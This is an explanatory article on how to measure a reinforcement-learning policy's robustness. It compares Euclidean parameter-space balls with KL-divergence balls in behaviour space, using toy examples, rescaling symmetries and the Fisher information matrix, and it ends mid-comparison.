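# Measuring how robust a policy is: Euclidean balls in parameter space and KL-divergence balls in behaviour space

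## What does it mean for a policy to be robust to small changes?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a policy by acting and receiving rewards. A policy is a rule π(a|s) that gives a probability to each action a in each state s. A neural network now usually computes these probabilities, which are determined by its parameters θ (its weights, from a few hundred to billions). A policy is robust to small changes if policies close to it earn nearly as much reward.

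Robustness to small changes matters because every training update moves the policy's parameters, θ, so a score measured now belongs to a policy that the next update will replace. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) found that a single update to a simulated robot's policy often changed its score greatly, and argued that the spread of scores near θ represents an agent better than the score at θ itself. Two policies can be near each other in their parameters or in how they act, and a robustness figure can depend heavily on which kind of nearness is used.

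### A cart, a road and a ditch

A small example is enough to define most of the terms. A cart has two states, road and ditch, and two actions, straight and swerve. Going straight on the road earns a reward of 1 and keeps the cart on the road. Swerving earns nothing and puts the cart in the ditch, where it stays forever and earns nothing whichever action it takes.

When the actions form a finite list, the standard policy is the softmax. Each action gets a score, and a formula turns scores into probabilities:

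$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \frac{\exp \theta(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp \theta(s,a')}$$

This is the tabular form, as in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026), with one parameter for each pair of state and action, so the cart has four parameters. In a large network the scores come from the last layer, but the formula is the same. Suppose the road scores are 7 for straight and 0 for swerve, and both ditch scores are 0. On the road the cart swerves with probability 1/(1+e⁷), about 0.0009.

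Policies for continuous actions, such as the torques at a robot's joints, are usually Gaussian. The network outputs a mean action, and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation σ. In the simplest version, which *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents alongside the softmax, the mean is a linear function of the state, θᵀs.

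The return J(π) is the expected sum of rewards under the policy, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the discount as a probability 1−γ that the interaction ends at each step. With γ = 0.99, this gives the cart about 100 steps on average. If z is the gap between the two road scores, the cart's return is J = 1/(0.01 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 91.6 out of a possible 100 at z = 7.

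One more quantity is necessary, the state-visitation distribution, which records how often each state comes up when the policy acts:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$$

For the cart, the discounted state distribution gives the road a weight of 0.917 and the ditch 0.083. The ditch's weight is this large, even though the cart swerves less than once in a thousand steps, because a cart that enters the ditch never leaves. Some papers drop the factor (1−γ), so their weights add up to 1/(1−γ) rather than 1. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) does this, and it is worth checking which convention each paper uses before comparing their numbers.

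### Two meanings of "close"

Estimating a policy's robustness requires choosing a neighbourhood around the policy, a size for that neighbourhood, and a way to summarise the returns of the policies inside it. The main disagreement is over how to define the neighbourhood.

The Euclidean parameter ball contains every parameter vector within ordinary distance r of θ:

$$B_r(\theta) = \{\theta' : \|\theta' - \theta\|_2 \le r\}$$

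Defining a Euclidean ball requires only the network's weights, not data or an environment. But its radius r has no natural scale, since a step of length 2 is enormous for a network with weights near 0.01 and trivial for one with weights near 100. Many researchers therefore rescale the ball. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, perturbs each layer by a fixed fraction of that layer's norm.

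Measuring closeness in behaviour means comparing action distributions, and the usual yardstick is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. For two Gaussian policies with the same σ, it is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ², so moving a one-dimensional mean by one standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Total variation is a simpler measure. It is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions, which equals the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If the cart's score for going straight on the road falls from 7 to 5, the probability of swerving there rises from 0.0009 to 0.0067. The total variation between the old and new road behaviour is 0.0058, and the KL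 divergence is 0.0040.

A policy has an action distribution in every state, so one divergence per state has to become one number. The expected-KL ball does this by averaging:

$$K_\varepsilon(\pi) = \{\pi' : \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot|s))\right] \le \varepsilon\}$$

*Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022) writes the set this way, over all policies. A given network can produce only some of them, so in practice the search is over parameter vectors θ′ whose policies satisfy the inequality.

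This definition requires two choices that the Euclidean ball does not. The first is which policy goes first, since KL is not symmetric. For the cart's change on the road, putting the new policy first gives 0.0076 instead of 0.0040, and the order also affects which kinds of change produce a large KL. The second is which states to average over. From here on, unless stated otherwise, KL means forward KL (the original policy first), averaged over the states that the original policy visits. Schulman's trust region, a limit on how far one training update may move the policy, uses the same two choices. They are convenient because states collected by running the original policy once can be used to check any number of candidates.

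Other conventions are legitimate. Kuba and colleagues prove their convergence results for a broad family of neighbourhoods and penalties, and allow simple state distributions such as the uniform one. A stricter option is to bound the KL divergence at every state rather than on average. Schulman and colleagues' theory calls for this stricter bound, but they used the average instead because the stricter bound imposes one constraint per state. They reported that the average version performed about as well in their experiments.

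On the cart, two parameter changes of exactly the same length already pull the measures apart:

| Change to the cart's parameters | Euclidean length | Expected KL | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 91.6 |
| Road score for straight, 7 to 5 | 2 | 0.0037 | 59.7 |
| Ditch score for straight, 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.036 | 91.6 |

The two changes are equally large in Euclidean distance. In expected KL, the ditch change is ten times as large as the road change, yet it doesn't reduce the return, while the road change reduces it by a third. The example is contrived, because real environments rarely contain a state where the choice of action has no effect, but it shows that neither distance can be used as a substitute for lost return.

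Much of the literature on "robust reinforcement learning" studies how a fixed policy performs when the environment changes, rather than what happens when the policy itself changes. Some of this work also uses KL balls, but places them around transition probabilities. For example, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) lets the distribution of the next state vary within a KL divergence ε of the training environment's and seeks the policy with the best worst-case return. Although the notation is nearly identical to that for KL balls around policies, this ε does not measure how far one policy is from another.

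### Worst case, average, or chance of a collapse

A fixed neighbourhood contains infinitely many policies, each with its own return, and the most cautious summary is the lowest of these returns. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train for this worst case. They adapt sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for the most damaging perturbation within a small parameter ball and then improves the network at that perturbed point. Their formal definition of a flat maximum is stricter and requires the return to stay exactly constant out to some radius. The cart's policy does not meet this definition at any radius, because its return rises or falls whenever z changes.

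A less strict measure is the average return over random changes to the parameters, typically Gaussian noise. A third is the probability that a random change causes a large drop in return. All three are easy to compute for the cart, and they give very different results for the same policy. Within a ball of radius 2, the worst change lowers the road score for straight by √2 and raises the score for swerve by √2, which reduces the return to 39.3, a loss of 57%. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 on each of the four parameters also has a typical length of 2, but the average return under it is 85.8, a loss of only 6%. About 3.5% of these random changes cut the return by half or more.

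The average and the worst case disagree because they depend on the slope differently. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows this for the loss of image and text classifiers, and the same algebra applies to return with the signs reversed. Random noise pushes uphill as often as downhill, so the slope cancels out of the average. To leading order, this leaves half the noise variance times the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), which is the total curvature over all directions. The worst case keeps the slope, and where the slope is not zero, its leading term is the radius times the length of the gradient. Where the slope is zero, the worst case depends instead on the curvature in the single most curved direction. Andriushchenko and colleagues scaled each weight's noise to the weight's size,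 but the same contrast holds without the scaling. The cart's slope is not zero, since a wider gap between the road scores always helps, so its worst case looks far worse than its average.

The average case is also easier to measure than the worst case. An average can be estimated by drawing samples, and the error shrinks as more are drawn. Finding the worst case requires a search, and stopping the search too early makes a policy look more robust than it is. For classifiers, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that 20 steps of a gradient-based search were typically enough. The search is harder when returns are estimated from noisy trial runs.

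The best-known version of the large-drop probability comes from Rahn and colleagues. They take a trained policy, apply one random training update, measure the return, and repeat this 1,000 times from the same starting point. Their "left-tail probability" is the share of returns that fall between zero and half the mode, or most common return. They use the mode rather than the mean because a heavy tail pulls the mean away from the policy's usual return. The training algorithm's own updates produce the perturbed policies, so the neighbourhood is neither a Euclidean ball nor a KL-divergence ball. This makes the measure directly relevant to further training but harder to apply to other kinds of disturbance.

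*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) keeps the same random updates but reports the standard deviation of the returns. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, this was 799 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm) and 196 for a variant that penalises heavy-tailed predictions of return. A standard deviation includes improvements as well as failures, so it measures fragility less directly than a tail probability does. Nisioti and colleagues instead fix the amount of damage and report the distance. Their "neighbourhood width" is the size of perturbation at which half of the perturbed policies no longer solve the task. They count a task as solved when the return, rescaled so that 0 is an untrained network and 1 is the best method's average, reaches at least 0.5.

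### Where a small change can grow

Parameters do not produce return directly. They determine action distributions, and these, acting through the environment, determine return:

$$\theta \;\longrightarrow\; \pi_\theta(\cdot|s) \;\longrightarrow\; J(\pi_\theta)$$

A small change can grow at either link. At the network link, a slight shift in the weights may change the action probabilities a lot or not at all. At the environment link, a slight shift in the action probabilities may send the agent into different states, with different rewards from then on. In the cart's road change, the growth happens mostly at the environment link. The action probabilities shift by less than 0.6 percentage points at any one step, but the cart risks swerving at every step on the road and can't recover once it does. The ditch's share of visits rises from 8% to 40%, which lowers the return.

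Something similar happens in less artificial settings. In simulated walking and running tasks, Rahn and colleagues took policies one update away from the same original and paired successful runs with failing ones. In nearly every pair, the two policies collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. In the walking task, this ended the episode. In the running task, the robot got stuck in a low-reward state, though it sometimes recovered. Because they chose only policies already known to be fragile, the pairs are evidence of how such failures happen, but not of how common they are.

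A Euclidean ball limits the input to the network link, and a KL ball limits its output. For small steps, the Fisher information matrix converts between the two. Neither ball directly limits the environment link. The expected-KL ball averages over the states that the original policy visits, but the new return depends on the states that the changed policy visits. Schulman and colleagues faced this problem when predicting the return of an updated policy from data gathered under the old one. They used the old visitation frequencies in place of the new ones. This approximation matches the true return to first order, but that does not establish how large a step can be before the approximation becomes unreliable.

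## Why can a small parameter change alter behaviour greatly, or not at all?

Two weights are enough to show how badly parameter distance can misjudge a change in behaviour. Suppose a robot reads one sensor value s, and its policy's mean action is

$$\mu(s) = w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 s)$$

The function relu, short for rectified linear unit, returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Many networks use it in their hidden layers. With weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), the mean action equals s whenever s is positive. With weights (100, 0.01), the network multiplies s by 100 and then by 0.01, so the mean action is the same in every state. The two settings give one policy, which earns the same return in any environment. Yet they react very differently to small changes:

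| Change | Mean action at s = 1, from (1, 1) | Mean action at s = 1, from (100, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.1 to w₁ | 1.1 | 1.001 |
| Add 0.1 to w₂ | 1.1 | 11 |

Adding 0.1 to w₂ moves the action by 0.1 in one case and by 10 in the other. For a Gaussian policy with σ = 1, the KL divergence at this state is 0.005 nats in the first case and 50 nats in the second, which is 10,000 times larger for a step of the same length. This happens because each weight's effect is proportional to the other weight, so the action is very sensitive to w₂ when w₁ is large and insensitive to w₁ when w₂ is small.

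### One policy, many Euclidean balls

The example works because relu(αz) = α·relu(z) for any positive α. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. If the unit has a bias (a constant added to its input), the bias must also be multiplied by α, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. Each hidden unit has its own α, so *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d free scale factors for a layer of d units. For example, a policy with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units has 128 scale factors that can be changed without affecting its actions.

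Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this symmetry to challenge the popular hypothesis that classifiers do better on new data when their loss is flat around the trained weights. Their argument about worst-case sharpness starts by shrinking the first layer until its norm equals any chosen radius r, and enlarging the second layer to compensate. The function is unchanged, but a step of length r can now set the first layer to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input. The worst loss in the ball of radius r is then at least as high as that of the best constant function.

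The same construction applies to policies. For any radius, however small, the weights can be set so that they give exactly the original policy while the ball around them contains a policy that ignores the state. The worst-case return over that ball is therefore at most the best return that a policy ignoring the state can achieve.

Curvature is no better a measure. The rescaling multiplies second derivatives within the first layer by 1/α² and those within the second by α², so a suitable α can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large. Dinh and colleagues also considered the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant, and proved that it is infinite around every minimum of such a network. Their proof uses rescaling to map a small box of parameters in this region to infinitely many others that do not overlap. They could not find a similar trick for sharpness measured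 within a random subspace, but they found one when they allowed weight normalisation, a common reparameterisation that stores each weight vector as a length and a direction.

These existence proofs show that Euclidean flatness is a property of a particular set of weights, not of the policy they produce, but they don't show that training leads to weights as lopsided as (100, 0.01). The exact symmetry also fails for sigmoid and tanh activations, and many control policies use tanh. Still, tanh(z) is close to z for small z, so a tanh unit with small inputs can be rescaled a fair amount with little effect.

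Scaling the perturbation to each layer's norm, as Nisioti and colleagues do, fully fixes the two-weight example but not a layer whose units have different scales. If a layer contains a (1, 1) unit and a (100, 0.01) unit, their outgoing weights have a combined norm of about 1, so a perturbation of 10% of that norm, spread evenly, adds about 0.07 to each. In the second unit, that 0.07 changes the action by 7. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) raised this objection to the fixes then available and called the general problem unsolved. Transformers, the networks behind language models, complicate the problem further. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that they have richer symmetries than rescaling, and that a meaningful sharpness measure must first factor these out. A different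 fix is to use Fisher information, which measures a step by its effect on the action distribution.

### Directions that change nothing

Rescaling is one of several ways to change the parameters without changing the policy. Another is to add the same number to every action's score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For the cart, this accounts for two of the four parameter directions (one per state), so on average half the squared length of a random step has no effect on the policy. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) found the same problem in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* when comparing networks that score actions. Shifting the last layer's bias changed every score but not the choice of action, so they compared probabilities instead of raw scores.

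Other directions are null only for the states the agent meets. If a ReLU unit's input is negative in all of those states, the unit outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without effect. Its incoming weights can also change without effect until the unit's input becomes positive in one of those states. Similarly, a weight attached to a sensor that always reads zero has no effect, but it can start to matter if the sensor reads something else. Testing on recorded states can't distinguish such a weight from one that never matters.

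Reordering hidden units gives parameter vectors that lie far apart but define the same policy. Swapping two units, along with all their weights, never changes the output, whatever the activation function. A layer of 64 units has 64! orderings, about 10⁸⁹. But points on the straight line between two orderings usually define different policies. For example, if one unit has incoming and outgoing weights (1, 1) and another has (3, −1), the action at s = 1 is 1 − 3 = −2 in either order. Halfway between the two orderings, both units have weights (2, 0) and the action is 0.

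Separately trained networks can also behave alike despite having very different parameters. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 transformers trained on a problem in number theory. Pairs of models agreed on 99.2% of test predictions on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%, although large barriers separated the models in weight space. A modest Euclidean ball around any one of them would exclude the other 49.

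Two studies give some evidence that policy networks have redundant parameters. Tang, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *The Ladder in Chaos*, tracked every weight of policies learning simulated control tasks. Roughly 10% to 40% of the weights in the later layers barely changed, and the policy moved steadily along very few directions while oscillating along the rest. This is weak evidence of null directions, because a weight that barely changed during training might still affect behaviour if it were changed in some other way. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, tested redundancy more directly by training a generator to produce a policy network's weights from a short code, with a loss that compared behaviour instead of weights. The code could be up to five orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter vector and still reproduce most of the range of behaviour.

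### Random steps and worst steps

Even where no direction is exactly null, most directions in a large network do very little. Let g be the gradient of the action in some state with respect to n parameters. A small step δ changes the action by about g·δ. Among steps of length r, the worst one points along g, while a random one is nearly at right angles to it:

$$\text{worst change} \approx r\,\|g\|, \qquad \text{typical random change} \approx \frac{r\,\|g\|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

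The gap is a factor of about 1.4 with two parameters and 1,000 with a million, so tiny examples give little sense of how large it can be. More generally, if the action distribution depends on only k of the n directions, a random step puts on average k/n of its squared length in those k directions.

Sampling uniformly inside the ball rarely produces smaller parameter changes, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. In 1,000 dimensions, a uniformly drawn point has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being less than 99% of the radius from the centre. A thousand random draws are in effect a thousand steps of nearly full length, almost none of them in a dangerous direction.

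The worst step also avoids exact symmetries. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient of a loss has no component along a continuous symmetry of that loss, since moving that way leaves the loss constant. In a small attention model where rotating two weight matrices together changes nothing, the fraction of the gradient along the symmetry was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, compared with 0.35 for a random step.

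*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares random steps with deliberately damaging ones in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Gaussian noise was added to all the weights, scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety stayed flat up to some noise level and then collapsed. At σ = 0.01, over 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score exactly unchanged (with 99% confidence). A gradient search for the most damaging direction, with the step length held equal, found one that ruined every score at the smallest scale tested.

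Two details weaken this contrast. Noise of 0.01 per weight adds up to a step of length about 840 over 7 billion weights, so the worst-case search had a lot of room. The score could also stay the same while behaviour changed, because each answer was marked only as right or wrong. Within the flat region, the models often phrased their answers differently while still getting them right. When Chen and colleagues used tests based on the probabilities that the models assigned to text, the results changed smoothly, with no flat region.

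Training updates follow gradients, so they are not random steps. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work on "policy churn", in which a single update to a typical value network (one that estimates the return from each action) changed the highest-rated action in about 10% of states. This may be partly because, when two actions are nearly tied, a small change in their values can reverse which one is picked.

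### Measuring both distances during training

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, checked how well parameter distance tracks output distance in ordinary training. They defined the output distance between two networks f and g as

$$\|f-g\| = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\,|f(x)-g(x)|^2}$$

and estimated it by running both networks on the same batch of inputs. A few hundred examples gave an estimate within a few percent. Their main subject was a convolutional network learning to classify small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and they compared its parameters and outputs between single updates, between epochs (full passes through the data), and against the starting point.

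Early in training, a given parameter change produced a larger output change than it did later, and the ratio settled only around the time test error stopped improving. For most of training, epochs with larger parameter changes tended to have smaller output changes. When both distances were measured from the starting point, they had a clear positive relationship, though its slope also changed. Three networks with different random starting weights began far apart in parameter space and moved further apart, but they started as nearly the same function and at first followed nearly the same path through function space.

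All of this concerns image classifiers, whose inputs come from a fixed dataset, whereas a policy's own actions help to determine its inputs.

In *Function-Space Learning Rates*, Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2025) estimated how much the latest update to each layer's weight matrix, taken alone, changed the network's outputs. Doing this exactly would require a separate gradient for every output on every example, so they took the gradient of one random weighted sum of all the outputs instead. The variance of the update's effect on that sum equals the mean squared output change.

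In a small transformer trained with a fixed learning rate, the output change per update fell during training for every type of layer except the input embedding, where it rose. Updates to the second matrix in each feedforward block changed the outputs about ten times as much as updates to the final readout layer, even though the readout acts on the outputs directly. A single Euclidean radius therefore allows different amounts of behaviour change in different layers and at different stages of training.

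### Two early remedies

Two groups, both first publishing in 2017, dealt with the problem by using the network's outputs to set the size of weight perturbations, though neither was trying to measure robustness.

Plappert and colleagues wanted agents to explore. The usual method adds fresh noise to each action, which makes behaviour jittery. They added noise to the weights instead, so that an agent behaves unusually but consistently for a whole episode. The difficulty was choosing the noise level σ, because the right value depends on the network and shifts as it learns. Their procedure was:

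1. At the start of an episode, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weights, and act with the perturbed network until the episode ends.
2. At regular intervals, compare the perturbed and original policies on a batch of states and compute a distance d between their actions.
3. If d is below a target δ, multiply σ by 1.01. Otherwise divide it by 1.01.

The distance d depended on the learning algorithm. For DQN (deep Q-network), which scores each action in a fixed list, d was the forward KL divergence, and the target δ was the divergence that ordinary random exploration would cause. With four actions and a random choice 10% of the time, δ is 0.078 nats. For DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which outputs continuous actions, d was the root-mean-square change in the action, and δ was the standard deviation of the action noise that parameter noise replaced, typically 0.2.

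In the two-weight example at s = 1, this rule would settle near σ = 0.14 for weights (1, 1) and near σ = 0.002 for weights (100, 0.01), so the typical change in the action is 0.2 in both cases. But the rule cannot treat the weights separately. With σ = 0.002, almost all of the change comes from the noise on the weight of 0.01. Plappert and colleagues reduced such imbalances with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer to a common spread.

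Across 21 Atari games, weight noise often beat action noise and mostly matched it in the rest, but it made no progress on the hardest exploration games. With DDPG, it was the only method to learn two simulated control tasks with very sparse rewards. These experiments compared adaptive weight noise with action noise, not with fixed-size weight noise, so they support exploring through the weights more than the adaptive rule.

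*Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (2017) is about neuroevolution, which improves networks by random mutation and selection. Randomly mutating every weight of a large parent network usually destroys its abilities. Lehman, Chen and colleagues recorded the inputs a parent received during its evaluation and used them to test mutations without running the environment again.

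The simpler method, safe mutation through rescaling, picks a random direction and searches along it for the step length at which the outputs on the recorded inputs change by a target amount. Like a single σ, this step length scales all the weights' changes together, so a few sensitive weights determine how far the others can move. The other method, safe mutation through gradients, divides each weight's random mutation by that weight's sensitivity, which is the average size, over the recorded inputs, of the outputs' gradient with respect to the weight.

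Lehman and colleagues built a toy model with outputs y₀ = 100·w₀·x₀ and y₁ = 0.1·w₁·x₁, so that one weight has 1,000 times the effect of the other. On a task that required tuning both weights, the rescaling method performed poorly and the gradient method succeeded.

Dividing each weight's mutation by its sensitivity removes the scaling problem exactly for the two-weight policy. At s = 1, the weights (100, 0.01) have sensitivities 0.01 and 100, so the division turns raw mutations δ₁ and δ₂ into 100δ₁ and 0.01δ₂. The new action is (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂), the same as for weights (1, 1).

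The experiments supported the idea, though unevenly. On a memory task with a recurrent network of about 1,300 weights, Lehman and colleagues mutated each finished solution 50 times with every method. Gradient-scaled mutations preserved significantly more performance than plain ones, whichever method had evolved the solution. The same network therefore looked robust or fragile depending on the shape of the noise. In a robot maze with a 16-layer network, rescaling did poorly. So did a version of the gradient method that needs less computation because it adds up gradients before taking their size, which lets opposite effects cancel. But on networks with 32 to 101 layers and up to about a million weights, this version did best, solving the task significantly more often than plain mutation.

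This method is risky for weights with almost no measured sensitivity, because dividing by a number near zero produces an enormous mutation. The mutation is harmless on the recorded inputs, but its effect on other inputs is unpredictable.

Later work builds on both ideas. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) uses adaptive weight noise in both levels of a two-level controller. Milsom and colleagues turned their measurements into a training method, FLeRM, which records how much each update changes the output of a small model and sets each layer's learning rate in a larger one to match. In most of their tests, this largely stopped the best learning rate from shifting as the model grew. In *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026), Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues criticised action matching as short-sighted, because small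 differences in action compound over an episode, and compared policies by the states they visit instead.

Scaling weights one at a time also ignores how their changes combine. Starting from (1, 1), adding 0.1 to both weights moves the action at s = 1 by 0.21. Adding 0.1 to one and subtracting 0.1 from the other moves it by only 0.01. The two steps have the same length and the weights are equally sensitive, so distinguishing the steps requires a measure that accounts for pairs of weights.

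## How does Fisher information connect the two neighbourhoods?

The Fisher information matrix, F, has an entry for every pair of parameters. A small parameter step δ produces a KL divergence of approximately ½δᵀFδ. A small KL ball is a set of policies, and this formula gives its shape in parameter space, which is usually very different from a Euclidean ball.

### Why KL divergence is quadratic for small steps

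Take a single state s and move the parameters from θ to θ + δ. The forward KL divergence is the average fall in log-probability over actions drawn from the original policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\delta}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\pi_\theta(a|s) - \log\pi_{\theta+\delta}(a|s)\right]$$

For small δ, a Taylor expansion replaces the second logarithm with

$$\log\pi_{\theta+\delta} = \log\pi_\theta + \delta^\top\nabla\log\pi_\theta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top(\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta)\,\delta + \dots$$

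The zeroth-order terms cancel, since both are log π_θ. The first-order term is −δᵀ𝔼[∇log π_θ]. Because ∇log π_θ equals ∇π_θ/π_θ, averaging it under π_θ gives the sum of ∇π_θ over all actions, which is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more briefly that KL is never negative and equals zero at δ = 0, so δ = 0 is a minimum and the gradient there must be zero.

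For the second-order term, differentiating ∇π/π once more gives

$$\nabla^2\log\pi = \frac{\nabla^2\pi}{\pi} - (\nabla\log\pi)(\nabla\log\pi)^\top$$

The first part averages to zero for the same reason as before. The minus sign in front of the expansion then makes the remaining part positive, which leaves ½δᵀF_sδ with

$$F_s = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)^\top\right]$$

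The expected-KL ball averages over a state distribution that stays fixed as δ varies, so F is simply the average of the F_s:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\right] \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}[F_s]$$

*Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026) proves the single-distribution version for policies, with an error that shrinks faster than the squared length of δ. Reverse KL has the same second-order term, as *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) notes, so swapping the two policies changes only the third-order and higher terms. In the cart's road change, a step of 2 is large enough for those terms to matter. The forward and reverse divergences on the road were 0.0040 and 0.0076 nats, while the quadratic formula gives 0.0018 for both.

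The formula does separate the two steps that per-weight scaling could not. In the two-weight policy at s = 1, with σ = 1, the mean action has derivatives w₂ and w₁ with respect to the two weights, so

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1w_2 \\ w_1w_2 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix}$$

At (1, 1), every entry of the Fisher information matrix is 1. Adding 0.1 to both weights gives a predicted KL of 0.02 nats (the exact value is 0.022). Adding 0.1 to one weight and subtracting it from the other gives a predicted KL of zero (the exact value is 0.00005). Without the off-diagonal entries, the prediction would be 0.01 nats for both steps.

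### The KL ball as an ellipsoid

Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of F, and write δ in terms of its eigenvectors, with coefficients cᵢ. The condition ½δᵀFδ ≤ ε becomes

$$\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2 \le 2\varepsilon$$

To second order, the KL ball of radius ε is an ellipsoid in parameter space. Its semi-axis along the i-th eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix is √(2ε/λᵢ), where λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The more a direction changes behaviour, the shorter the ellipsoid is along it. If λᵢ is zero, the ellipsoid is unbounded in that direction.

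A Euclidean ball has the same radius in every direction. It fits inside the ellipsoid only if r is at most √(2ε/λ_max), and it contains the ellipsoid only if r is at least √(2ε/λ_min). For F = diag(100, 0.01) and ε = 0.01, those radii are 0.014 and 1.41. A Euclidean ball with r = 0.1 lies between them, so it includes some policies well outside the KL ball, with a KL divergence of up to 0.5 nats (50 times ε), and leaves out many policies inside the KL ball.

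### Near-deterministic policies

For a policy with two actions, let z be the gap between their scores and p = 1/(1+e⁻ᶻ) the probability of the first. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 1−p for the first action and −p for the second. Averaging the squares gives

$$F = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The Fisher information is largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as the policy saturates (one action takes nearly all the probability). The table shows how far z can move within a KL limit of 0.01 nats, calculated with the Fisher formula and with the exact divergence.

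| p | F | Fisher semi-axis | Exact limit, z falling | Exact limit, z rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 4.47 | 2.62 | 11.0 |

The approximation is very accurate near p = 0.5. At p = 0.999, it allows a change in z about 16 times as large, but it is no longer reliable. Lowering z by the full 4.47 reduces p to 0.919, and the true divergence is then 0.079 nats, almost eight times the limit.

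The same formula explains why the cart's ditch change had ten times the KL of its road change. The ditch gets only 8% of the visits, but the cart chooses each action there with equal probability, so F is 0.083 × 0.25 = 0.021. On the road F is 0.917 × 0.00091 = 0.0008, because the policy there is saturated.

For a Gaussian policy, by contrast, F increases as the policy becomes less random. The derivative of its log-density with respect to the mean is (a−μ)/σ², and F is the average square of this, 1/σ². Moving the mean by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats at σ = 1 and 50 nats at σ = 0.01. The quadratic formula is exact here for steps of any size. So as training makes a policy more deterministic, a KL ball of fixed size covers a larger region of a softmax policy's score parameters but a smaller region of a Gaussian policy's mean parameters. The type of policy therefore matters when comparing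 the robustness of early and late checkpoints at a fixed ε.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a two-joint robot has a policy whose parameters are the mean torques at each joint. The policy adds noise with σ = 0.1 at the first joint and σ = 10 at the second, so the Fisher information matrix is F = diag(100, 0.01). In task A, the gradient of return is g = (1, 0), so to first order return depends only on the first joint's mean torque. In task B, g = (0, 0.5), so to first order it depends only on the second's.

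To first order, a step δ changes return by gᵀδ. In a Euclidean ball, the worst drop is r‖g‖, as before. In the KL ellipsoid, minimising gᵀδ with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint ½δᵀFδ = ε gives

$$\delta^* = -\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,\frac{F^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1}g}}, \qquad \text{worst drop} = \sqrt{2\varepsilon\,g^\top F^{-1}g}$$

| Worst first-order drop in return | Policy A | Policy B |
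|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball, r = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| KL ball, ε = 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.71 |

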